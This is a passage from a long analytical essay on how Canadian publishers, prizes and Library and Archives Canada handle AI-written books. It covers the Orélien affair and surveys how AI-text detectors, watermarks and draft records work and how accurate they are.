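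Suing an author for breaking a clause that forbids AI may not be worth the money at stake. Suppose a small press pays a $3,000 advance, prints 1,500 copies at $5 each, and then learns that AI wrote much of the book. If it withdraws the book, it has lost $10,500, not counting its editors' time. A lawyer and a technical expert could easily cost more than that, and the author may have spent the advance. The clause is still useful because it lets the press cancel the contract without a long argument about whether AI was forbidden.

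Coach House's promise is also narrower than LAC's declaration in one way and stricter in another. An author who had AI plan every scene but wrote every sentence herself could truthfully promise Coach House that her book contains no AI-generated material, though she might have gone beyond the limited support that LAC allows. An author who kept one AI-written page would break that promise, but her book would fall well outside LAC's category of primarily AI-generated work. To make LAC's declaration with confidence, a publisher would have to ask its authors about LAC's terms as well as its own.

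Like Wilcox, Lisa Quinn, president of the Association of Canadian Publishers, is sceptical of detectors. In Avis's account of her interview, she says they offer "truthiness rather than truth", because they give only a likelihood. Given her view, the association's members are unlikely to start screening manuscripts to satisfy an ISBN agency.

Quebec's publishers had earlier presented trust as a selling point. In a May 2025 brief, their association, ANEL (2025), complained of bogus AI texts sold online, including a dangerous book about Manitoba mushrooms. It concluded that the public was better off buying the work of authentic authors from professional houses. This is good advice for someone buying a mushroom guide, since a professional house would probably have an expert read it. It is less convincing as a guarantee that a human wrote the book, because checking the facts reveals little about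 who wrote the sentences.

### What prizes ask of publishers

Canada's main literary prizes rely on publishers much as publishers rely on authors. The Giller Prize and the Writers' Trust both bar AI-written works, according to CP24's *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* (2026). Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, says publishers work closely with their authors and can judge better than a prize organisation whether an author used generative AI.

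An editor can gather some evidence of authorship that a prize juror with a hundred novels to read cannot. When she asks for a new ending, she can see how long it takes to arrive and whether it sounds like the rest of the book, and she can ask the author why a character behaves as he does. But she didn't see the work that came before the manuscript, and her publisher has a financial interest in its nominee, because a major prize can multiply a novel's sales. The publisher also has a reputation to protect, so it might investigate a serious allegation thoroughly, but it has little reason to look for problems before someone alleges one.

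In September 2026, the Canada Council for the Arts, which administers the Governor General's Literary Awards, had no policy on AI in the books it considers for the awards. It was working on one, and Caroline Lussier, its director of arts promotion, hoped to have it ready for the next competition. The Council had already published guidance on AI in the projects it funds and in the assessment of grant applications.

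The prizes' organizers were answering questions about the Prix Goncourt, a French award that had just dropped a Canadian author's first novel without waiting for his publisher to reach a conclusion.

### The case of *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, says he began *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying") in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. The Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal received the manuscript on 12 September 2025. A year later the novel was a success in France, where it won the Prix du Roman Fnac, run by the retail chain Fnac, and was one of the 16 novels on the Goncourt's first list. Fnac's magazine published an interview with Orélien on 21 September 2026 (Muratore (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac*).

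An anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude", a play on the chatbot's name, accused Orélien of writing almost the entire novel with AI. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) traces the affair to this account and a later analysis with the AI detector Pangram. Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and left some uncertainty.

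Orélien denied it. On 23 September, 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that detectors gave clearly contradictory results and that both of his publishers still trusted him. Two days later the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list, calling it "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence". Orélien also faced allegations of plagiarism in older work. Boréal suspended its promotion of the novel.

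Boréal first responded on 13 October with a statement in which Orélien repeated that AI had written no part of the novel. He admitted to plagiarism in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026). Boréal condemned the plagiarism without reservation but acknowledged that it had no proof of AI use (Fragasso-Marquis, *Utilisation de l'IA*, 2026). Boréal could not independently verify the manuscript's history before September 2025, and it kept the book on sale (Glorieux, *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations*, 2026).

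This was a fair position given what Boréal knew. A record of plagiarism gives people a reason to doubt an author's word, but it isn't evidence about a different book that he says he began in 2017. A reliably dated copy of a 300-page draft from 2019 would be strong evidence that a person wrote that version, because ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022, but it wouldn't rule out a later rewrite with AI.

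On 21 October Boréal changed its position. It had gathered all the working versions of the novel and commissioned an outside analysis, which, according to its statement, found "traces of AI tags in the metadata" (Nacer, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, 2026). Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its text, such as when the file was created and with what program. Boréal said this new evidence indicated the use of AI in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI to create the novel. It said it would not reprint the book or publish anything else by him (La Télé, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026).

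The same day, Orélien acknowledged that he had used AI for research, according to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026). He still denied using it to write the book. The headline of RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), "The book was written by me", comes from his defence.

Boréal didn't specify which metadata it meant, so outsiders can't tell how much the finding proves. Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, considers the finding important new evidence, but says it still doesn't show precisely what the AI did. For example, if the tags came from text pasted out of a chatbot, that text could have been a page of the novel, which would contradict Orélien, or notes about the price of a bus ticket, which would support him. To tell which, someone would need to know where the tags were in the files and whether the text beside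 them appeared in the published book.

The Académie considered the novel very largely the product of AI, while Boréal said only that AI had played a part in the writing process. Boréal's statement would be true even if Orélien had only asked a chatbot to rephrase two pages. Its finding therefore makes some AI use more likely, but it doesn't confirm that AI wrote most of the book.

Part of the quarrel between Orélien and Boréal may be about wording. Someone who used AI only for research can truthfully say that it didn't write any of his book. He can truthfully say that he never used it to create the book only if research isn't part of creating a novel, and many novelists would say it is. A publisher that asks authors exactly what they used AI for will have a clearer answer to rely on than one that accepts a general assurance.

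Philippe Claudel, the Académie's president, defended the exclusion on 23 October by citing both the suspected AI use and the plagiarism. In RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), he says the results agreed regardless of the detector. This is hard to reconcile with the contradictory results reported a month earlier, unless the Académie used other detectors or tested different passages.

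Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, offers the strongest dissent. She argues that literary institutions blame one author to protect their own authority, that accusers mixed Orélien's old plagiarism with the new charge about AI, and that people are too quick to suspect Black intellectuals of fraud. Boréal's finding doesn't refute her criticism of the institutions, because the Académie reached its verdict nearly four weeks before Boréal announced any evidence from the files. Even if the verdict was right, the jurors who first listed the novel and the booksellers who gave it a prize had also failed to notice anything wrong, yet Orélien bore almost all the consequences.

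The French book trade, meanwhile, has carried on much as before. In *Tout ça pour ça!*, an opinion piece of 17 November, Morales (2026) notes with some amusement that juries had awarded the autumn prizes, the Brive book fair had closed with record sales, and publishers were already thinking about January.

### Whether LAC's rule would have changed the outcome

LAC's rule almost certainly didn't apply to Orélien's novel, because a French-language publisher in Montreal would normally get its ISBNs from BAnQ. An ISBN beginning with 978-2 on the Boréal edition would confirm this.

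The rule would have made little difference to an English-language publisher in the same position. The publisher would have made the declaration in good faith, relying on the author's assurances, and LAC would have learned of the dispute from the newspapers. LAC would then have had to decide whether an unspecified use of AI in the writing process went beyond limited support. Boréal hasn't publicly established whether it did, even with every working version of the novel and an outside analyst.

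The cap on ISBNs would have been even less relevant, since a single novel needs only two or three numbers.

### Whether an unchecked declaration is worth having

Avis objected to LAC's rule on the grounds that an unchecked declaration restrains only honest people, and the Canadian Authors Association has asked LAC how it will check declarations. Friedman raised a similar objection to the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, for which the Guild takes the author's word without examining the manuscript. She wrote that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful", and asked how anyone can certify that an author didn't use AI if nobody can be certain. Friedman belongs to the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it, so she had no obvious interest in criticising the program.

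Friedman worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't entirely honest about AI. After talking to small presses that had run their authors' work through Pangram, she guessed that 25% to 50% of books, particularly non-fiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She calls this a hunch. It also doesn't measure dishonesty, since some of those authors may have told their publishers or used AI only in ways their contracts allow. But the presses had tested work by authors under contract, and the whole chain depends on such authors' assurances.

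Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that the mark depends on a contract. For each title, the author signs a licence guaranteeing that humans wrote the text. An author who signs knowing that her book contains AI-generated text would be liable for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and probably for consumer fraud. Rasenberger thinks most authors are honest, and that few of the others would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars for a logo they don't need. She adds that much of the economy relies on promises that the courts will enforce.

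The arithmetic partly supports her. Even a 1% chance of paying $200,000 costs an author $2,000 on average, which is probably more than the logo would earn. But Rasenberger also says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no fund for litigation. An author who knew this might put the chance of paying anything far below 1%. The Guild is more likely to send a warning letter or ask Amazon to take the book down, either of which would cost it much less than suing.

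The Guild also limits how many books one person can certify in a year, and readers can use its public database to look up who certified a book.

LAC's declaration creates much less liability, because a publisher risks only its access to a free service. Losing that access matters little to a self-publisher with one book, who already has the two ISBNs she needed, but far more to a press with 30 new titles a year. The threat is therefore weakest for one-time applicants, who know exactly how they made their books. Established publishers, which have the most to lose, mostly don't know how their authors work.

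A declaration can still influence people who are neither scrupulous nor dishonest, a group that Avis's objection doesn't cover. Friedman notes that some authors don't understand the risks or think their own use of AI is acceptable. A novelist who has a chatbot polish her dialogue may never have considered whether the result counts as AI-generated text. If she learns from her contract that it does, she may stop, or at least mention it to her editor.

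The declaration has to be clear, however, and people have to notice it. In Coach House's contract, the author affirms the point directly. LAC instead treats registration as a declaration, so a publisher could make one without reading the paragraph on AI. LAC could easily fix this by adding a tick box for each title.

Even a careful author could easily sign a false declaration in good faith. A reader commenting on Friedman's article describes a manuscript in progress for years. Its author would have to remember whether AI fixed any of her sentences or rewrote a paragraph in the third draft, and know whether her first editor used it without telling her. A promise limited to what she knows, like the Guild's, is fairer to her than one that covers every sentence in the book.

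A third defence of declarations is that they make later action easier. Boréal justified its break with Orélien partly by saying he had repeatedly assured it that he hadn't used AI. Without those assurances, it would have had to argue that using AI was wrong in itself, which many people dispute, rather than that he had misled it. Similarly, if LAC found that a publisher had knowingly made a false declaration, it could act on that without having to show that the book was bad or that the publisher had requested too many ISBNs.

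This works only when evidence emerges. In Boréal's case, getting it took a month of public controversy, the author's working files and an outside analysis. A publisher might investigate that thoroughly when a prize-winning novel has caused it a scandal, but LAC would hardly do so over two free ISBNs.

Declarations can also do harm. Friedman worries that authors will falsely accuse rivals they dislike, since calling someone's prose AI-written is already a common insult online. If the accused author has signed a declaration, the insult becomes an accusation of fraud, which the author may be unable to disprove. One commenter said that authors can't prove their declarations are true and nobody can prove them false.

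Friedman has argued that a writers' association with a strict ban on AI in its awards doesn't have a real policy unless it enforces the ban with outside detection tools. Wilcox and Rasenberger oppose using these tools because they don't consider them accurate enough, though Rasenberger says the Guild will use one when that changes. A private service called Verify My Writing already uses a detector, Pangram, to give each manuscript a human score from 0 to 100, and offers a seal to those that score at least 95. This check doesn't rely on the author's honesty, but it does rely on the detector's accuracy.

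### Disclosure instead of exclusion

A publisher can also disclose what AI did and let others decide whether they object. Since at least 2023, publishers have been able to record this in ONIX, the standard data format they use to send shops and libraries book details such as title, price, ISBN and contributors. BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023) introduces guidance from EDItEUR, the international body that maintains the format, on how to credit several types of AI contributor.

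This suits mixed cases much better than a single declaration of human authorship. The publisher of a children's story could name the woman who wrote it and credit AI with the pictures. The Halifax self-publisher could state in her travel guide's record that AI wrote it, whereas LAC gives her no place to say so when she registers. EDItEUR considers it more realistic for publishers to be open about AI with trading partners and readers than to give it up altogether.

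An ONIX record depends on the publisher's honesty as much as LAC's declaration does. EDItEUR says that some resellers limit or ban AI-made books, and gives this as a reason for reputable publishers to identify theirs. The same restrictions give less reputable publishers a reason to leave the field blank. People are generally less truthful about AI when the answer could lose them a sale or an ISBN. LAC could probably collect fairly honest figures on AI-made books if it asked about them and did not act on the answers. Using the answers to apply a cap would give the publishers it most wants to identify a reason to lie.

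The Prix Pascal, the French prize for fiction written with AI, avoids this problem because entrants can admit to using AI without being disqualified. An entrant could still understate in her technical file how much the AI did. Avis reports that the organisers contrast their approach with that of prizes that try to detect AI with tools that disagree with one another. They launched the prize in the week that Boréal broke with Orélien, as Qué!'s *Boréal rompe con Thélyson Orélien por usar IA* (2026) also points out. Euronews thought the timing was terrible, while Avis thinks it was deliberate.

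Some authors disclose their use of AI without the incentive of a prize. In *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l'IA, en toute transparence*, Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux (2026) interviewed the French writer Sébastien Bailly, who says openly that he uses AI in his writing, and contrasted him with Orélien. The comparison is a little unfair, because it assumes that Orélien had the same thing to disclose, which he denies. It does show that an author who admits using AI from the start is hard to expose, since critics who dislike how Bailly works can't accuse him of hiding it.

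The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency*, part of its recommendations for the national AI strategy, favours a proportionate, risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI. The paper discusses AI in general, but the argument also applies to books. If publishers had to label every novel whose author used an AI grammar checker, most novels would soon carry the label, and readers couldn't use it to find the ones AI had written.

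A risk-based rule would require a label on an AI-written guide to edible mushrooms even if its publisher never issued anything else, but it might not require labels on one publisher's 200 AI-made love stories. LAC's cap would allow an ISBN for the mushroom guide and refuse ISBNs for most of the love stories. Readers who care about human authorship for its own sake would want the love stories labelled too, since they could enjoy one, come to no harm, and still feel cheated on learning that an AI had written it.

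## Whether AI-written text can be detected

Coach House Books and the Authors Guild rely on authors' word partly because they consider AI-text detectors inaccurate. The University of Florida (2026) reported that its computer scientists had also judged commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". But other recent evaluations found that the best detectors catch nearly all text that AI wrote alone and almost never flag human prose. Accuracy depends heavily on the detector, and even more on whether a person and an AI both worked on the text.

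### How detection works

The oldest method measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so software can look up the probability of each word in a finished text. The software multiplies these probabilities, inverts the product, and takes the root that matches the number of words. The result is called perplexity. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If each 1/4 were 1/100, the perplexity would be about 14. AI systems mostly pick probable words, so their text tends to score low. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the sentences vary.

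An instruction manual is predictable whoever wrote it, so predictability alone is weak evidence that AI wrote a text. Binoculars, a free detector, tries to allow for this by comparing the text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to a language model) with how predictable a second model's choices would have been at the same points. It still did poorly on fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) collected 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words, with one human version and five AI versions for nearly every prompt. Binoculars scored 56 on a scale where 100 means no errors of either kind. Short passages also cause errors. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a Binoculars threshold set on passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) wrongly flagged 29% of human passages of ten tokens as AI-written.

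Most commercial detectors are now classifiers. The developer collects human and AI texts, labels them, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts the labels well. Pangram's developer pairs human texts with AI "mirrors" that closely match them, so that the network can't succeed by learning that, for example, people usually write restaurant reviews. The developer then retrains the network on the examples it got wrong. A classifier that Russell and colleagues trained on their own stories scored 99.9. Another, which used only narrative choices such as flashbacks and how explicit the moral is, still scored 93.

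Classifiers are weaker evidence because they give a score without a reason. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts them with plagiarism software, which can show the matching passage. General-purpose AI models do give reasons. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for just asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. The prize later cleared the story's author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that Granta was only a few months early, since the newest models now match specialised detectors. But the models' reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more likely to be wrong about prose that AI had written from a person's ideas when it cited a date in the text as proof that the text predated AI.

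A watermark is a pattern that the AI's maker adds as the model writes. In a simple version, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, so a 400-word human text should contain about 200 of them, give or take 10 or 20. A text with 260 would be six standard deviations above that, which happens by chance about once in a billion texts. A watermark is therefore far better evidence than a resemblance to other AI writing. But it exists only if the maker added it, and a publisher needs the maker's help to read it. A text without a watermark may still be AI-written. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, writes that we would live in a different world if people had insisted on watermarks from the start.

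Experienced readers can also recognise AI prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, accept that experts do this well but say it is too slow for large volumes of text. Speed matters less to a small press, whose editors read every book they publish several times, than to an ISBN agency, whose staff read none. Friedman mentions that her copyeditor, an avid Kindle Unlimited reader, says she can even tell novels written by ChatGPT from those written by an Asian model. An editor's impression is a good reason to ask an author questions, but it is as hard for the author to rebut as a detector's score.

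### What the evaluations found

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages, including 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000, and on AI versions written by four models. The novel excerpts averaged nearly 1,000 words. Pangram made no mistakes on the novels. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.45% of the human excerpts and missed at most 3.2% of the AI ones from any one model. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.25% and missed at most 0.6%. The free detector, RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 53% of the human excerpts, which may partly explain detectors' bad reputation. These results make all four detectors look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold using the same passages.

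In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings on 495 human passages and on passages that three AI models wrote on matching topics. The human passages were about 500 words each and came from well-known writers. All were written before 2022, and a third were fiction. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, or 10%, a much worse result than in the earlier study. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a basic prompt. They missed between 10% and 18% when the AI imitated a particular author, though far fewer in fiction. Rewriting also lowers accuracy.

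If a test finds no errors in 165 passages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit after *n* error-free cases is 3/*n*. Desai and colleagues used a much larger sample of 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, averaging about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none, so Pangram's true false-positive rate on similar texts is probably below about 0.03%.

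There are reasons to treat these results with some caution. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram Labs. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth complains that four Pangram employees co-wrote an earlier study that used Pangram to find AI text in American newspapers. Bender objects that the company publicises tests of only one kind of error at a time, and says that perfect scores often mean something is wrong with the test. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint suggests that the detector may have memorised well-known old books and learned that they are human-written. That could apply to the Gutenberg novels that Jabarian and Imas used.

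In *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, however, Brinsa (2026) ran the whole novel through Pangram in blocks, and 44% of it came out on the AI side. This is one person's test of one very odd book, and it is hard to reconcile with a perfect score on 1,000 excerpts from old novels. But if Pangram had simply memorised the classics, it should have easily identified *Moby-Dick* as human-written.

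### How many flags would be wrong

A low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations, because most authors are innocent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 manuscripts are AI-written. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 would make 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so a third of the flagged authors did nothing wrong. With a false positive rate of 1%, 9 of 99 flags would be false. The same calculation with measured rates gives very different results for different detectors.

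| Detector and test | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| Originality.ai, fiction (Epoch AI) | 99% | 9.7% | 99 | 87 | 47% |
| GPTZero, novels by people and Claude Opus 4 (Jabarian and Imas) | 96.8% | 0.45% | 97 | 4 | 4% |
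| Gemini 4 Carbon, mixed genres (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | 97 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The share of submissions that are AI-written matters as much as the detector. Kobo rejected about 36% of its submissions for suspected AI. If that were the true share, the detector in the first row would be wrong about only 9% of the books it flagged. At a literary press where 1% of manuscripts are AI-written, the same detector would give about 50 false flags for every 9 correct ones. A literary press such as Coach House therefore has more reason than Kobo to distrust a mediocre detector, even if its error rates are the same for both.

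With the best detectors, however, few flags would be wrong in either place. Wilcox's view that the tools are unreliable is out of date for a long English text that AI wrote by itself, though it was reasonable in 2023 and still is for some products.

### Writers working in a second language

Much of the distrust of AI detectors goes back to a 2023 study of English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?* that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. After the researchers had AI revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. The likely explanation is that learners use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is), and the detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI.

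Schnell cautions that the result may not hold for current systems, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. Pangram reports no false positives on the same 91 essays for version 3.3 of its detector. This is weak evidence, because the company warns in its notes on Pangram 3.1 that developers can easily train on published tests. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also cites work showing that a carefully built detector need not be biased against non-native writers. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that the pattern does not hold in Czech, where essays by non-native writers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

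Non-native English writers may still be at a disadvantage because they are more likely than native speakers to have AI correct their English, and detectors often flag text corrected this way.

### Books that a person and an AI both worked on

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts of academic papers that AI had lightly edited. For abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions, while GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates rose to 80% for Pangram and 49% for GPTZero. The flags had some basis, since AI had changed the text, but a publisher that took them to mean AI wrote the abstracts would be wrong.

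The journal Nature tested an article by Elena Vicario, who works on research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario says she wrote the draft herself, had AI polish it, and then had people edit it. An older version of Pangram rated it 100% AI and a newer one 96%, according to Zhang (2026), in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* ("Can we really trust AI to judge texts?"). Zhang explains that the percentage summarises how strongly each section resembles AI text, not how much of the article AI wrote. Nature also found that the same passage could score differently on its own than as part of the whole article.

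Researchers disagree on how to label texts that combine human and AI work. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as AI prose if any AI had edited it, although in one collection the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram's developer labels a text as AI only above a certain amount of editing. In a sample of 860 documents, the best models gave the expected label to about 80% of texts with human ideas and AI prose, and to 96% or more of texts that were entirely AI.

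Translation, which LAC lists in its rule, is even harder to detect. The Decoder reports that Pangram 3.0 classed AI translation as light assistance, along with spelling corrections. LAC would probably call a book translated by AI primarily AI-generated. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram 4.1, according to its documentation, is not meant to judge AI translations. A publisher that used it to check a translated novel would be going against its developer's advice.

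It may become possible to detect AI's ideas in human prose, which would matter for novels written from an AI outline, but results currently depend on the model used. In the same sample, Claude Fable 5.2 identified AI ideas in 98% of the texts that people had written from them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%, and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

### Why a score for a whole book doesn't show that it is "primarily" AI-generated

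Chakrabarty and colleagues scored each novel by the percentage of its passages that Pangram gave any label except "Human Written".

A book could get that score if AI wrote its second half, or if a person wrote the whole book and then had AI polish the second half. LAC would probably treat these cases differently, since it allows grammar checks. An AI draft that an author had reworded line by line might score close to zero.

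The share of books counted as substantially AI-written also depends on the cutoff, and LAC hasn't set one. Among the novels Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, lowering the cutoff from 50% to 10% would have raised that share from 15% to 24.9%.

A book's length can make it easier to distinguish AI use from accidental flags. If a detector wrongly flags 0.45% of passages, an 80-passage human novel has about a 30% chance of at least one false flag, but it would be practically impossible for half the book to be flagged by accident if the errors were independent. They may not be, because one author's habits run through a whole book, and Brinsa's result for *Moby-Dick* shows how large this effect might be. Still, a very high score for a modern novel is much more likely to reflect AI involvement than chance, though it can't show what kind of involvement.

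### What drafts and file records can prove

Records of how a manuscript developed give more direct evidence on that question. A version history can show whether a chapter grew over three weeks, with false starts and deleted scenes, or whether 4,000 finished words were pasted in at once. A file's metadata can also help. Metadata led Boréal to drop Thélyson Orélien.

But these records cover only the file, and the words may have come from elsewhere. One writer who commented on Friedman's article drafts whole books in the program Scrivener and moves them into Word at the end, so the Word file alone would make a human-written book look as if it had appeared overnight. Copying a file can also change its dates, and some people write by hand. Another commenter, who sells software for recording the writing process, says every writer he spoke to would rely on drafts to prove authorship, but warns that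 revisions are easy to fake. Even a genuine record of every keystroke wouldn't show whether the author was composing a sentence or copying it from another screen.

The best records of how a book was written are those that somebody else holds. If an editor received a full draft by email before ChatGPT came out, the author can't have altered that copy since. A saved chatbot conversation containing a paragraph that later appeared in the book would be similarly strong evidence that the author used AI. Proving that no such conversation took place is much harder. An author who has lost her early drafts may be unable to show that she wrote the book herself, so a publisher shouldn't treat missing records as proof that she used AI.

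### Screening and proof

A detector can be accurate enough for choosing which manuscripts to check more closely, but not for deciding what happens to their authors. In screening, a false flag means some lost time and an awkward conversation for an honest author. According to Zhang, the American Association for Cancer Research has used Pangram to screen peer reviews. When the association asked one reviewer about an unusual result, the reviewer admitted using AI.

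NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that a prospective client told the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had flagged her writing sample as AI-generated. McGraw says she wrote every word, but she didn't get the job, and she has since changed her writing style. Nobody has established whether the detectors were wrong, which is why treating their scores as proof is a problem.

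Running a second detector isn't an adequate safeguard. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and the two detectors disagreed on 118 of them. Even when two detectors agree, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both may react to the same feature of an author's style.

In a Canadian civil case, a publisher would have to show that its claim was more likely true than not. A flag from the detector in the invented 5% example would meet that standard on the numbers alone, since two-thirds of its flags are correct. But a publisher that cancelled every flagged contract would wrong a third of the flagged authors. A flag from the best detectors is much stronger evidence that AI had a part in the text. It still wouldn't show whether the author had broken a contract that allowed AI to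 correct her grammar, and it would come with no reasoning for her to challenge.

The evidence therefore supports using a good detector to choose whom to question, but not refusing an ISBN or cancelling a contract on its score alone. A publisher would have a much better case if nearly every passage of a novel were flagged, the author's account kept changing, and the files contradicted it. Jabarian and Imas suggest first deciding the maximum tolerable rate of false accusations, such as 1 in 200 human texts, and then adjusting the detector to stay within that limit. A publisher should set the limit much lower for cancelling a contract than for sending an email.

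LAC could afford to screen some books. At the list price that Desai and colleagues give, screening an 80,000-word novel would cost about $40 (US) with Pangram 4.1 and about $3 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But LAC normally receives a book only after publication, when the ISBN is already on the cover.
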